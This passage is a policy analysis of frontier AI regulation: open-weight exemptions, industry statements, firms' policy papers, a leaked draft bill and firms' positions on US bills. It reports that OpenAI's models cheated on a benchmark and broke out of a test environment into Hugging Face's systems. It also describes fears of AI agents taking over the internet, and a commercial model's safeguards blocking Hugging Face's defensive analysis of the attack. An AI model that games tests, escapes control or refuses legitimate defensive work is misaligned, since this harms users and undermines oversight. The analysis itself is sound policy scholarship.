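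Delays pass down in the same way, because if a review holds back a leader's model, every firm waiting to build on it waits too. The current American laws require no such review, so for now this objection applies to release approval and pacing limits, not to SB 53 or the RAISE Act. California's law has been in force for less than a year. Economists needed several years of data to study how European privacy law affected small app makers, and comparable evidence on AI start-ups will take time to collect.

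## Open-weight developers and the exemptions they seek

The American frontier laws classify developers by computation and money, regardless of whether they publish their models' weights. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can shut it down within minutes if ordered to, but a company that has published its model's weights cannot shut down the copies on other people's machines. Open-weight developers would therefore have a reason to oppose some safety rules even if they led the field.

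### Duties that depend on control

A closed developer can end all use of its model by switching off the servers it runs or rents, because all customer requests go to them. An open-weight developer can delete its own copy, but everyone else's will go on working. Correcting a dangerous flaw is a similar but milder problem. A closed developer can move every customer to a corrected version the same day, while an open-weight developer can only publish one, and people who want to exploit the flaw will keep the old version.

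Monitoring also requires requests to pass through the developer's systems. The developer of a closed model can notice that a customer keeps asking for help with a pathogen and close the account, though this costs money, and more as use grows. The developer of a downloadable model cannot see what people do with it unless they use a version that the developer hosts.

A law can also make developers responsible for what others do to their models. Customers usually fine-tune a closed model on the developer's own service, where the developer can refuse the job. But anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it in private, including to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. A law that covered every modified copy would make an open-weight developer responsible for changes made by people it had never heard of.

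In the earlier two-firm example, a rule helped the leader if it raised the follower's unit cost by more than twice as much as the leader's. A duty that one firm can perform cheaply and another cannot perform at all far exceeds that ratio. The open-weight developer can comply only by keeping its model closed, and so loses the benefits of openness, such as a reputation among programmers or sales of a related product.

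Other duties cost open-weight and closed developers about the same. Both can write a safety framework, test a model before release and publish a report on it. Protecting weights from theft costs open-weight developers less, because they don't need to guard weights after publishing them.

### The European exception

The EU AI Act exempts some open-weight developers from part of its paperwork. Providers of general-purpose models must normally keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Under the Act's text as of 27 July 2026, given in the European Commission's *Article 53*, the two documentation duties do not apply to providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information on its architecture and use. According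 to the Commission's *General FAQ*, such a provider based outside the EU may also be exempt from appointing a representative there.

The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. The European Commission's *Recital 104*, part of the preamble that gives the legislators' reasons, explains that publishing a model doesn't necessarily reveal what data it was trained on or how the developer complied with copyright law.

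A developer that charges for its model can lose the exception. Under the Commission's guidelines, as PPC Land describes them, a dual licence that requires commercial users to pay counts as monetisation. So does collecting personal data in return for access, unless the purpose is strictly security. The Act doesn't require developers to release the training data itself, so a model that falls short of the Open Source Initiative's definition may still qualify. Singapore's framework for generative AI is stricter, Qiu and colleagues note, because it calls for open-source developers to supply everything needed to retrain the model from scratch.

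The exception doesn't cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate smaller models with similar abilities. A provider whose model passes the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. Even under an open licence, it must do adversarial testing, reduce risks that arise from the model's use, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. It may argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, but these duties apply until the Commission agrees. An open-weight provider can do the testing as well as any other, but after release it can report only the incidents it hears about, and it can reduce a new risk only by publishing a safer version and hoping that people switch.

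The EU AI Act's open-source exception does little for the developers with the most to fear from the Act. It spares smaller models some documentation, part of which a serious open release needs anyway, and does not ease the duties that openness makes difficult. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists further relief elsewhere in the law, mainly for finished open-source AI systems that are not high-risk.

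The Commission has been more lenient with those who modify models. Even a firm whose changes are large enough to make it the provider of the modified model has to document only those changes.

### California's amendments

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, could have imposed a duty that open-weight developers were unable to perform. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and required their developers to be capable of a "full shutdown". Open-source programmers objected that if this duty extended to copies on other people's machines, the bill would in effect ban publishing large models. In June 2024 its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, amended it so that a full shutdown meant stopping only the models and modified versions that the developer controlled. A developer could then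 comply after a release by turning off its own copies.

Under the final text of Wiener's bill, a firm that spent more than $10 million and used at least 3×10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a model became the developer of a new model, with duties of its own. Wiener added the $10 million floor in August to protect start-ups that adapt other firms' models. If the fine-tuning fell below either threshold, the original developer still had to take reasonable care that the modified version would not cause or enable a catastrophe.

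The amendment on modified models helped open-weight developers less than the one on shutdown. Removing a model's refusals costs far less than the $10 million threshold, so the original developer would have remained responsible for the cheap modifications most likely to make a model dangerous. A closed developer would have had the same legal duty but been much better able to fulfil it. However, the duty was to take reasonable care, so a developer that had tested how its model behaved after hostile fine-tuning would have had a defence.

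The later American laws contain no comparable exemption, mainly because they ask for disclosure and not for control.

| Law or bill | Treatment of open weights | What an open-weight developer must still do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Lifts documentation duties below the systemic-risk line | Copyright policy and training summary; all duties above the line |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Limited shutdown to copies the developer controlled; made large modifications the modifier's responsibility | Reasonable care over smaller modifications |
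| SB 53 | No exemption; the framework's section on securing weights concerns unreleased ones | The same reports as a closed developer |
| RAISE Act | No exemption | The same framework and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Publishing weights does not lower a developer's tier | The same reports and audits; must obey emergency orders |

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a shutdown, so neither needs a clause to limit one. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders, but these bind only the original developer and those connected with it. If the weights were already public, the developer could stop hosting the model but do little else, and the copies would keep running. An official who knew this would want to act before the release, when a mistaken order could also do the developer the most damage.

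### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the negotiations of 2023

The European exception came out of negotiations in which two young companies had pressed for a much broader exemption. In November 2023, shortly before the final talks on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models, then a common name for general-purpose models. They proposed that developers adopt codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, and that the Act regulate the uses of AI instead of the underlying technology. Mistral, in Paris, and Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, had lobbied their governments for this approach. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, advised Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the Act had begun as a product safety law and should apply its duties to products.

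Mistral and Aleph Alpha were both far behind OpenAI and had little revenue over which to spread the cost of compliance. Mistral had published the weights of its first model that September, while Aleph Alpha sold access to its Luminous models without releasing the weights. Openness therefore can't explain why Aleph Alpha took the same side as Mistral. Possible explanations are their low rank and their nationality, since each company could hope that its government would protect a national champion.

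Despite the three governments' opposition, the December 2023 agreement kept binding duties for general-purpose models. It included the exception for open models and set the threshold for heavier duties at a level of computation that few models had then reached. In February 2024 Mistral released its strongest model, Mistral Large, without publishing the weights, and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the European Parliament complained that the company had presented itself during the negotiations as Europe's independent, open alternative to large American companies.

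### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must still show the Commission by other means that it meets its legal duties. The Commission also promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet kept every commitment as acting in good faith, and it could not impose fines until August 2026. A signature is therefore evidence of how a company chose to comply with the law, but much weaker evidence that the company supported it.

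OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Mistral signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but Meta refused. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. Meta was then the most prominent American publisher of open weights, but the Act's exception for open models did not cover its largest Llama 3.1 model, which it had trained with about 3.8×10²⁵ operations, well above the exception's limit. Meta's refusal is therefore what one would expect of an open-weight developer.

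xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter deals with severe harm and so comes nearest to a binding safety rule. The company's main complaint was about copyright. If xAI had wanted to escape safety duties because it trailed the leaders, it would have made the opposite choice.

Mistral's decision to sign the Code is harder to fit to any one explanation. A week before the Code appeared, Mensch joined the heads of more than forty other European companies in asking the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. Mistral sells to European governments, so after failing to get the rules removed or delayed, it had good reasons to be seen obeying them.

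Since then Mistral has alternated between open and restricted releases. It released Mistral Large 3 under a permissive licence in December 2025, but attached a revenue-based restriction to Medium 3.5 in 2026. On the Commission's reading of monetisation, that restriction probably disqualifies Medium 3.5 from the exception, even if the model is small enough. Mistral still publicly supports open weights, and it signed the industry statement of July 2026.

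### The open-weight statement of July 2026

The statement *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* appeared on 24 July, while American officials were considering whether to bar US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. It had 25 signatories on the first day, led by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing (Constantin, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026). Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed.

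The list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes Amazon, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face, Mozilla, Andreessen Horowitz and SpaceX, which owns xAI. It also includes Uber, Spotify and DoorDash, which are more likely to use open models than to compete with them. Anthropic is the only leading developer missing from it.

The signatories concede that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that competition among many developers lowers prices, that customers avoid dependence on one supplier, and that outsiders can find faults in a model they can inspect. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power. They also ask them to respect distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs,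 except where it involves unlawful copying of closed models. They do not ask for relief from any particular duty, such as testing or incident reporting.

Open-weight developers ask for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", and this is their sharpest dispute with advocates of testing. Regulators of ordinary products can often wait for a demonstrated harm because the maker can recall the product, but a developer cannot recall weights that are already public. If the first clear evidence of harm appears after release, a rule that requires such evidence applies too late for the developer to prevent the harm.

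A closed developer gave up little by signing, since no signatory promised to publish its best model. OpenAI already offered its gpt-oss models with open weights alongside its closed flagships. Two days before the statement, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two laboratories as sharing a position that set them against researchers, start-ups and other advocates of open models. Microsoft's support also fits poorly with its earlier position. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) notes that Microsoft's 2023 blueprint proposed having a regulator license models and acknowledged an unresolved tension between security and openness.

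Three days after the statement appeared, Amodei explained in an Anthropic post why the company had not joined it. He wrote that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, that harmless ones were "a public good", and that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would protect US developers from competition without stopping anyone dangerous. He asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

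If testimony against a company's interest deserves more weight, Amodei's rejection of the ban counts in his favour, since the ban would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. But it is limited evidence, because he was answering an accusation that Anthropic wanted the ban, and each of his alternatives would also burden rivals. Chip controls slow Chinese developers, and limits on distillation slow lagging firms that train on the leaders' models' outputs. Compulsory testing looks neutral but may not be.

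### Is an exemption safe?

The argument against exempting open models is that nobody can undo a release. Amodei adds that it is very difficult to put guardrails on open weights or monitor their use. His main example is biology, where he worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while vaccines and other defences would take years to reach people. He reports no experiment to support this. Barry estimates that open models trail closed models by six to seven months in cyber capability, which makes the concern more pressing. If that gap holds, the capabilities that trouble governments in today's closed models will be available for download within a year.

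The best recent evidence in favour of open weights comes from the attack on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the site's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Those models were closed and supervised by a leading laboratory, so keeping their weights private had not kept them under control. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with a commercial model, but the model's safeguards blocked the work. According to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, which it could run itself.

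The incident is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that no supplier can restrict. It is a single case, though, and a supplier could reduce the problem by giving trusted defenders fewer restrictions. The incident also offers little support for an exemption from testing, because GLM 5.2 could have been safety tested and still been available when Hugging Face needed it.

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database, replied to Amodei on his blog, antirez, that developers release open models after testing them and after closed models of similar ability have been on sale for some time. He considers leaks the real risk, because a closed model is only a few terabytes of data and a single disloyal employee could make it public. The risk of leaks is a strong reason to guard closed weights, but it does little to justify exempting open ones. If open-weight developers already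 test their models, a duty to test would add little to their work. The delay before open models are released helps only if somebody uses the time to strengthen defences.

Sanfilippo also suggested leaving dangerous branches of science out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this approach by removing text related to biological threats before training a model. The model then resisted as many as 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. It could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, so the method would not stop a user who already had the right documents. Amodei, too, sees promise in training methods that would make open weights safer, and wants tests to determine whether a given open model is dangerous.

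Evaluators can reasonably test a closed model with its safeguards working, because customers can't remove them from the developer's servers, although some will find ways around them. They have to judge an open model by what it can do after someone has removed its safeguards. Two equally capable models could therefore get different results, and the open one could be kept off the market while the closed one went on sale. Safety would justify the difference, but the closed developer would also profit from it. Amodei's support for such a test is consistent with both worry about pandemics and a company's worry about cheap competitors.

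Testing would also have to cover foreign developers, and Amodei says that would require China's cooperation. If the tests applied only to American developers, open-weight developers in the United States would lose ground to Chinese ones, and dangerous models could still come from abroad.

The evidence supports a narrow exemption. It makes sense to excuse open-weight developers from duties that nobody could perform after release, as Wiener's amendment on shutdown did. But because released weights cannot be recalled, testing before release is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one, so a general exemption from testing would remove it where it is most useful.

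### Openness and rank compared

The table sets each firm's rank and openness beside two of its public choices.

| Firm | Rank, late 2026 | Best model's weights | Code of Practice, 2025 | July 2026 statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Leader | Closed | Signed | Joined within days |
| Anthropic | Leader | Closed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Google | Leader on most measures | Closed | Signed | Joined within days |
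| Microsoft | No model in Arena's top ten | Some small models open | Signed | First day |
| Meta | Trails on tests, high in users' votes | Closed; Llama models open | Refused | First day |
| xAI | Trails | Closed; older models open | Signed one chapter | Signed, through SpaceX |
| Mistral | Trails | Open, some with licence limits | Signed | Signed |
| Cohere | Trails | Some open, with licence limits | Signed | Signed |

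The three leaders all accepted the whole Code. The two firms that did not, Meta and xAI, were both behind and had both published weights, but so had Mistral and Cohere, which were also behind and signed. The July statement separates the firms clearly only in its first day's list, which included Meta and Microsoft but none of the closed leaders. A few days later the closed leaders were split. Axios suggests that a company's source of income helps predict its view of open weights. That explains the positions of Nvidia, which trains no leading model but sells more chips when there are more models to run, and Microsoft, which earns money from cloud services whichever model its customers choose.

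Rank and openness are also hard to separate because a firm's rank partly determines its openness. Qiu and colleagues' model implies that developers of stronger models have more reason to keep them closed. Telling the two explanations apart would require a leading firm that published its best weights, or more lagging firms like Aleph Alpha in 2023, which kept its weights closed and still opposed binding rules.

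Current evidence suggests that a firm's openness predicts its stance better than its rank does when a rule would limit the release of weights or require control over copies that others hold. Objections to SB 1047's shutdown clause came from people who publish and modify models, whatever their position in the race. Neither openness nor rank seems to predict well whether a firm will accept duties to test and report. Mistral, which releases open weights, signed the Code, and both Mistral and Cohere signed while well behind the leaders.

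## What the companies ask for in their own policy papers

A company risks little by publishing a policy paper, because the paper doesn't bind it and outsiders can seldom see how hard its lobbyists push for what it requests. Game theorists call this cheap talk, a message that is as easy to send when false as when true, so sincere and opportunistic companies may both send it. The papers' details still deserve attention because, as Yandle observed, people who profit from a rule care more about its details than its principle.

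In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) asks for duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The computation threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws, and the spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that has no products. Covered developers would publish a risk report every six months and hire an outside evaluator, who would publish a review of it. To stop companies choosing the most lenient evaluator, a government agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Anthropic would give developers 15 days to report an incident, whereas New York's law and the FRONTIER Act allow 72 hours.

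Anthropic also wants some way to block unsafe models, but it lists options instead of choosing one. An agency might act if a developer skipped its evaluation, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could then impose fines, forbid further releases or restrict models already in use. Other options would limit the agency, for example by requiring it to sue in court or forbidding it to act on its own assessment of risk.

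In its *Public Policy Agenda* of the same month, OpenAI (2026) asked Congress to require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, to evaluate the most capable models. On 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer went further in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He called for mandatory national requirements before Congress adjourned, and for governments to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop. He also promised that OpenAI would hold back systems it could not make safe. But neither paper proposes an agency that could order a model off the market.

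| Issue | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a release | Fines, bans on release or limits on use, with several possible checks on the agency | OpenAI's own promise to stop; shared standards set by governments |
| Audits | Outside evaluator within six months of enactment, with a published review | Evaluations by CAISI, plus independent assessors |
| Preemption | Only after a strong federal law, and only for the functions it covers | State laws on the same frontier risks, after a comprehensive federal law |
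| Pacing | Limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, with government help | Slowing or stopping when safety requires it, under shared standards |

Both companies would let Congress displace some state laws, but Anthropic's conditions are stricter. The federal law would have to match the strongest measures in the framework, doubtful cases would go to the states, and compliance would not protect a company from lawsuits. OpenAI asks only that the federal framework be comprehensive. For now, Lehane wants states to agree on common safeguards that Congress can later adopt, which he calls "reverse federalism".

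Both companies propose rules that would spare start-ups. Anthropic's revenue and spending tests exclude them, and Lehane wants duties only for "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier. He adds that a federal law should not entrench incumbents or become a policy against open weights.

Two details of Anthropic's proposals could still hurt particular rivals. Penalties that rise with global revenue would cost Google or Meta more than Anthropic for the same violation, because most of their revenue comes from other businesses. Anthropic also wants official channels for reporting distillation attacks, which would burden the lagging firms that rely on distillation. Both proposals also have a public justification. A fine has to be large to deter a large company, and the European Union also ties its maximum fines to worldwide turnover. A distilled copy of a model may lack the original's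 safeguards.

### The dispute of September 2026

Anthropic had raised the idea of slowing down before Amodei's essay. In June, co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, head of the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, called for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow or temporarily pause development together (Quartz, 2026).

On 12 September, Amodei made the case for using that option. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for safety researchers to learn much from them. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Slowing down might give researchers an extra year or two before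 models reached critical abilities.

His plan had three steps. The first was the embedded evaluators that Anthropic had promised to admit. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek similar terms with authoritarian ones.

Altman agreed the same weekend and promised to admit evaluators too. He said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Hassabis also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Musk later said research was unlikely to slow but companies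 could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding releases would not address the danger Amodei described, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test.

Sacks published his reply on 13 September, and Burry and Cohere's Gomez objected too. On 15 September Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he cited as evidence that Meta had delayed a model.

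In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He objected to letting the industry police itself, so his argument supports public regulation, whereas Sacks argued that the companies did not need it.

Governments were less enthusiastic than the companies. Trump rejected a slowdown. In China, the *Global Times*, as quoted by Alberto, called the plan an attempt to hold the country back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". This is the rival-cost explanation applied to countries. Amodei's essay gave that explanation some support, since he also wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

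### Whether the leaders could slow down without a law

Sacks objects that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down whenever they liked. The objection is strong if those two companies alone make up the frontier, because they could then slow it by agreeing to slow down together. The evaluators that both have promised to admit could check that each was keeping the agreement. If they also want a law, they must want it to bind others.

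The two leaders could delay the frontier this way by no more than the length of their lead, however much they slowed down. Suppose the lead is four months, Epoch AI's figure for open-weight models. If the leaders worked at half speed and everyone else continued at full speed, the others would catch up after eight months. The frontier would then be four months behind where it would otherwise have been, and the followers would set the pace from there. If the leaders stopped completely, the others would catch up after four months, and the delay would again be four months, which is less than the year or two Amodei wants.

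The estimated delay is shorter unless Google, which led one capability index in November until Anthropic overtook it, joins the slowdown. But if followers learn from the leaders' models, slowing the leaders also slows the followers, and the delay lasts longer.

Two dominant competitors that privately agree to limit what they produce also risk an antitrust case, and Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. Gomez's complaint about a cartel is an early sign of the trouble they would face. Sacks tells the leaders to slow down without a law, but they cannot do that and also satisfy Gomez.

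Each company could legally slow down on its own, but the two are so close that the other would soon take the lead. As in the formal models, each needs a rule that binds both before it can slow down without falling behind.

Sacks is therefore right about the first few months. Amodei partly agrees, writing that laws take time and that companies "can and should voluntarily work together" in the meantime. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run is a small start. The reply to Sacks is convincing for a slowdown of a year or more, because the lagging companies would have to slow down too.

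### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October, *Politico* published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A company spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the June framework, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). The draft turned the framework's options into specific terms, and critics compared them with the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

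| Term | Anthropic's June framework | Anthropic's draft bill | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | An agency, directly or through a court | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Danger required | Significant risk of catastrophic harm | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | Imminent catastrophic risk |
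| Evaluators | Standards, with licensing to be explored | Registered with Commerce; can certify themselves | Licensed, for the largest developers |
| State laws | Displaced narrowly, after a strong federal law | Displaced on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports; no state suspension of models over catastrophic risk | Displaced on disclosure, audits and incident reports |

The harshest criticism concerned the draft's rules for blocking a model. A court could block one only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the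 advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

The draft also removed some existing powers. Only Commerce could seek a suspension, and no other federal agency could order one, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. States would lose the power too, so Calvin argued that the bill would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under current law. Commerce could not tighten the system later, because the draft gave it no power to set standards for evaluators or define a safe model.

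Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act but defended parts of it. As quoted by thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading laboratories had offered. He preferred its terms on auditors' continuing employment and access to information. He also thought someone who took safety seriously might limit the shutdown power if they didn't trust the executive branch. Anthropic had grounds for distrust, as CNA reports that the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

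In the same post, thezvi concluded that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government too weak to enforce rules against everyone. If so, the draft shows a selfish motive, but a different one from that in the rival-cost explanation. A high bar for blocking models protects every developer, though it helps the leaders most because their models are the most likely to be dangerous enough to block. A company mainly trying to slow its competitors would have little reason to make blocking so hard.

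Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within days. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, he conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough". He promised a clearer role for states in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating laboratories' ability to shut down a model. In a statement quoted by thezvi, he said that the court's standard should be meaningful but not so high that the government could never use the power. He defended the thresholds on the grounds that they were California's, but thought it was probably time to reconsider them.

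Critics asked why the draft ignored the summer's incidents. Cimino answered that it let a court stop a laboratory's internal use of a model and required a report when a model broke out and gained access to outside systems. thezvi objected that the attack on Hugging Face would not have met the thresholds, since nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. That is true of the harm the attack did, but the draft's test was the risk of such harm, so the government might have cited the attack as evidence of what the same agents could do next. It would still have had to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent.

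The draft left out pacing, and Cimino said the ideas were too new to put into legislative language. He also said some members of Congress would be reluctant to pass a bill that did not limit regulation at either the state or the federal level. The draft was therefore partly a bargaining offer, and it may be a better guide to what Anthropic would accept than to what it wanted. thezvi replied that anyone who circulates a bill is asking for what is in it.

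The framework had made preemption conditional on a rigorous federal law. The draft included preemption, but its federal rules were weaker than the framework's strongest measures. Nearly every disputed term had appeared in the June paper, either as an option or by reference to California's law, and the draft's blocking provisions used the options that restrained the government most. The June paper did not indicate which options the company would choose.

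Amodei took a stronger position in November. He wrote that a federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. By then Anthropic had faced a month of criticism and Democrats had won both chambers of Congress. Either could explain the change, but Anthropic's rank could not, because the company was at or near the top throughout.

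### How far the papers fit the pattern

Zuckerberg's objection adds another trailing company to the opponents of pacing, so the reactions fit the leader-laggard pattern fairly well, with Musk as the exception. But these were objections to a slowdown, so they are poor evidence of what Meta or Cohere thinks of audits or incident reports. Cohere, for instance, had signed the European Code of Practice.

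The leaders' own papers fit the pattern less well. OpenAI and Anthropic both ask for mandatory testing, as the pattern predicts, but they would exempt the entrants they would profit most from excluding. OpenAI does not ask for a blocking power, and Anthropic asks for one that its own draft made hard to use.

OpenAI's record also shows that endorsing a general idea can prove little. Tech Policy Press compared the company's 2026 paper on industrial policy with SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. The paper recommended auditing and incident reporting, both of which the bill would have required, yet OpenAI had lobbied for the veto. Tech Policy Press allows a sympathetic reading, that OpenAI objected to a state making such rules. By September 2026 Lehane was endorsing state bills and admitting that OpenAI had not previously supported some of them. He attributed the change to the recent jump in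 capabilities. He may well be right, but a company responding to a shift in politics could have given the same explanation.

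## Positions on United States bills, 2024 to 2026

A company commits itself to more by taking a position on a bill than by publishing a policy paper. Between 2024 and the end of 2026, American lawmakers made about ten proposals on which AI companies could take a position, ranging from disclosure rules and audits to protection from lawsuits and a ban on state regulation.

The table shows whether each position fits the leader-laggard pattern, in which leaders favour binding rules and other firms oppose them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google count as leaders throughout because their models stayed at or near the top of most capability rankings, although Google's slipped on some in 2026. Microsoft, Meta and xAI count as followers, and Andreessen Horowitz stands in for the start-ups it funds. The moratorium and the Illinois liability shield would have reduced companies' legal exposure, so opposing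 either counts as favouring binding rules.

The table gives no score for mixed positions, praise that came after a governor had signed the bill, or support or opposition that reached legislators only through lobbyists or trade groups. A dash marks an unknown position. The firm may still have lobbied in private, as companies often do. The table omits Mistral and Cohere.

| Bill | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | Meta | xAI | Andreessen Horowitz |
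|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Against: misses | Mixed | Against: misses | – | Against: fits | For: misses | Against: fits |
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | Mixed | Against: fits | For, through lobbyists | For, through lobbyists | For, through lobbyists | – | For: fits |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Against, then praise: misses | For: fits | – | – | Against, then praise: fits | – | Against: fits |
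| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Praise after signing | Mixed, then praise | – | – | – | – | Against: fits |
| SB 3444, Illinois, 2026 (liability shield) | For: misses | Against: fits | – | – | – | – | – |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 (annual audits) | For: fits | For: fits | Against, through a trade group | – | – | – | – |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California, 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Massachusetts evaluations, 2026 | Against: misses | For: fits | Against: misses | – | – | – | – |
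| FRONTIER Act, Congress, 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| California proposals, November 2026 | – | Partial welcome | – | – | – | – | – |

SB 813 and AB 1405 would be poor tests of whether leading and lagging firms take opposite sides, even if every firm's view were known, because the bills mainly concern auditors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

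### How often the pattern holds

The pattern holds in 12 of the 19 scored positions, or 63 percent.

| Firm | Scored positions | Positions that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 1 |
| Google | 2 | 0 |
| Meta | 2 | 2 |
| xAI | 1 | 0 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | 4 | 4 |
| All | 19 | 12 |

That is a weak result, because a prediction that every firm would always oppose binding rules would also have been right 12 times out of 19. A prediction that only Anthropic would favour them would have been right 17 times, missing only Musk's support for SB 1047 and OpenAI's for SB 315. Such a rule is easy to devise after seeing the answers, so its success proves little, but it does show where the problem lies. Anthropic supplies five of the six leader positions that fit, while only one of the seven positions taken by OpenAI and Google does.

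The other firms fit the pattern in six of seven cases. Four of those six involve Andreessen Horowitz, which trains no models, and the other two involve Meta, which had another reason to object because it publishes open weights.

Other ways of scoring barely change the result. Counting Google as a follower on the Massachusetts proposal, as its score on the Artificial Analysis index might justify, would raise the total from 12 to 13 of 19. Including positions taken through lobbyists and trade groups would give 14 of 23, or 61 percent. Scoring OpenAI's and Meta's praise for SB 53 instead of their earlier opposition would turn OpenAI's miss into a fit and Meta's fit into a miss, leaving the total at 12. Nineteen positions from six firms, several of them on closely related bills, are too few to support a finer distinction.

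### SB 1047 and Musk's endorsement

SB 1047 is the best test in the table because it would have bound well-funded followers as well as leaders and required more than disclosure, including outside audits and reasonable care to prevent catastrophe. Three of the five scored positions on it do not match the prediction.

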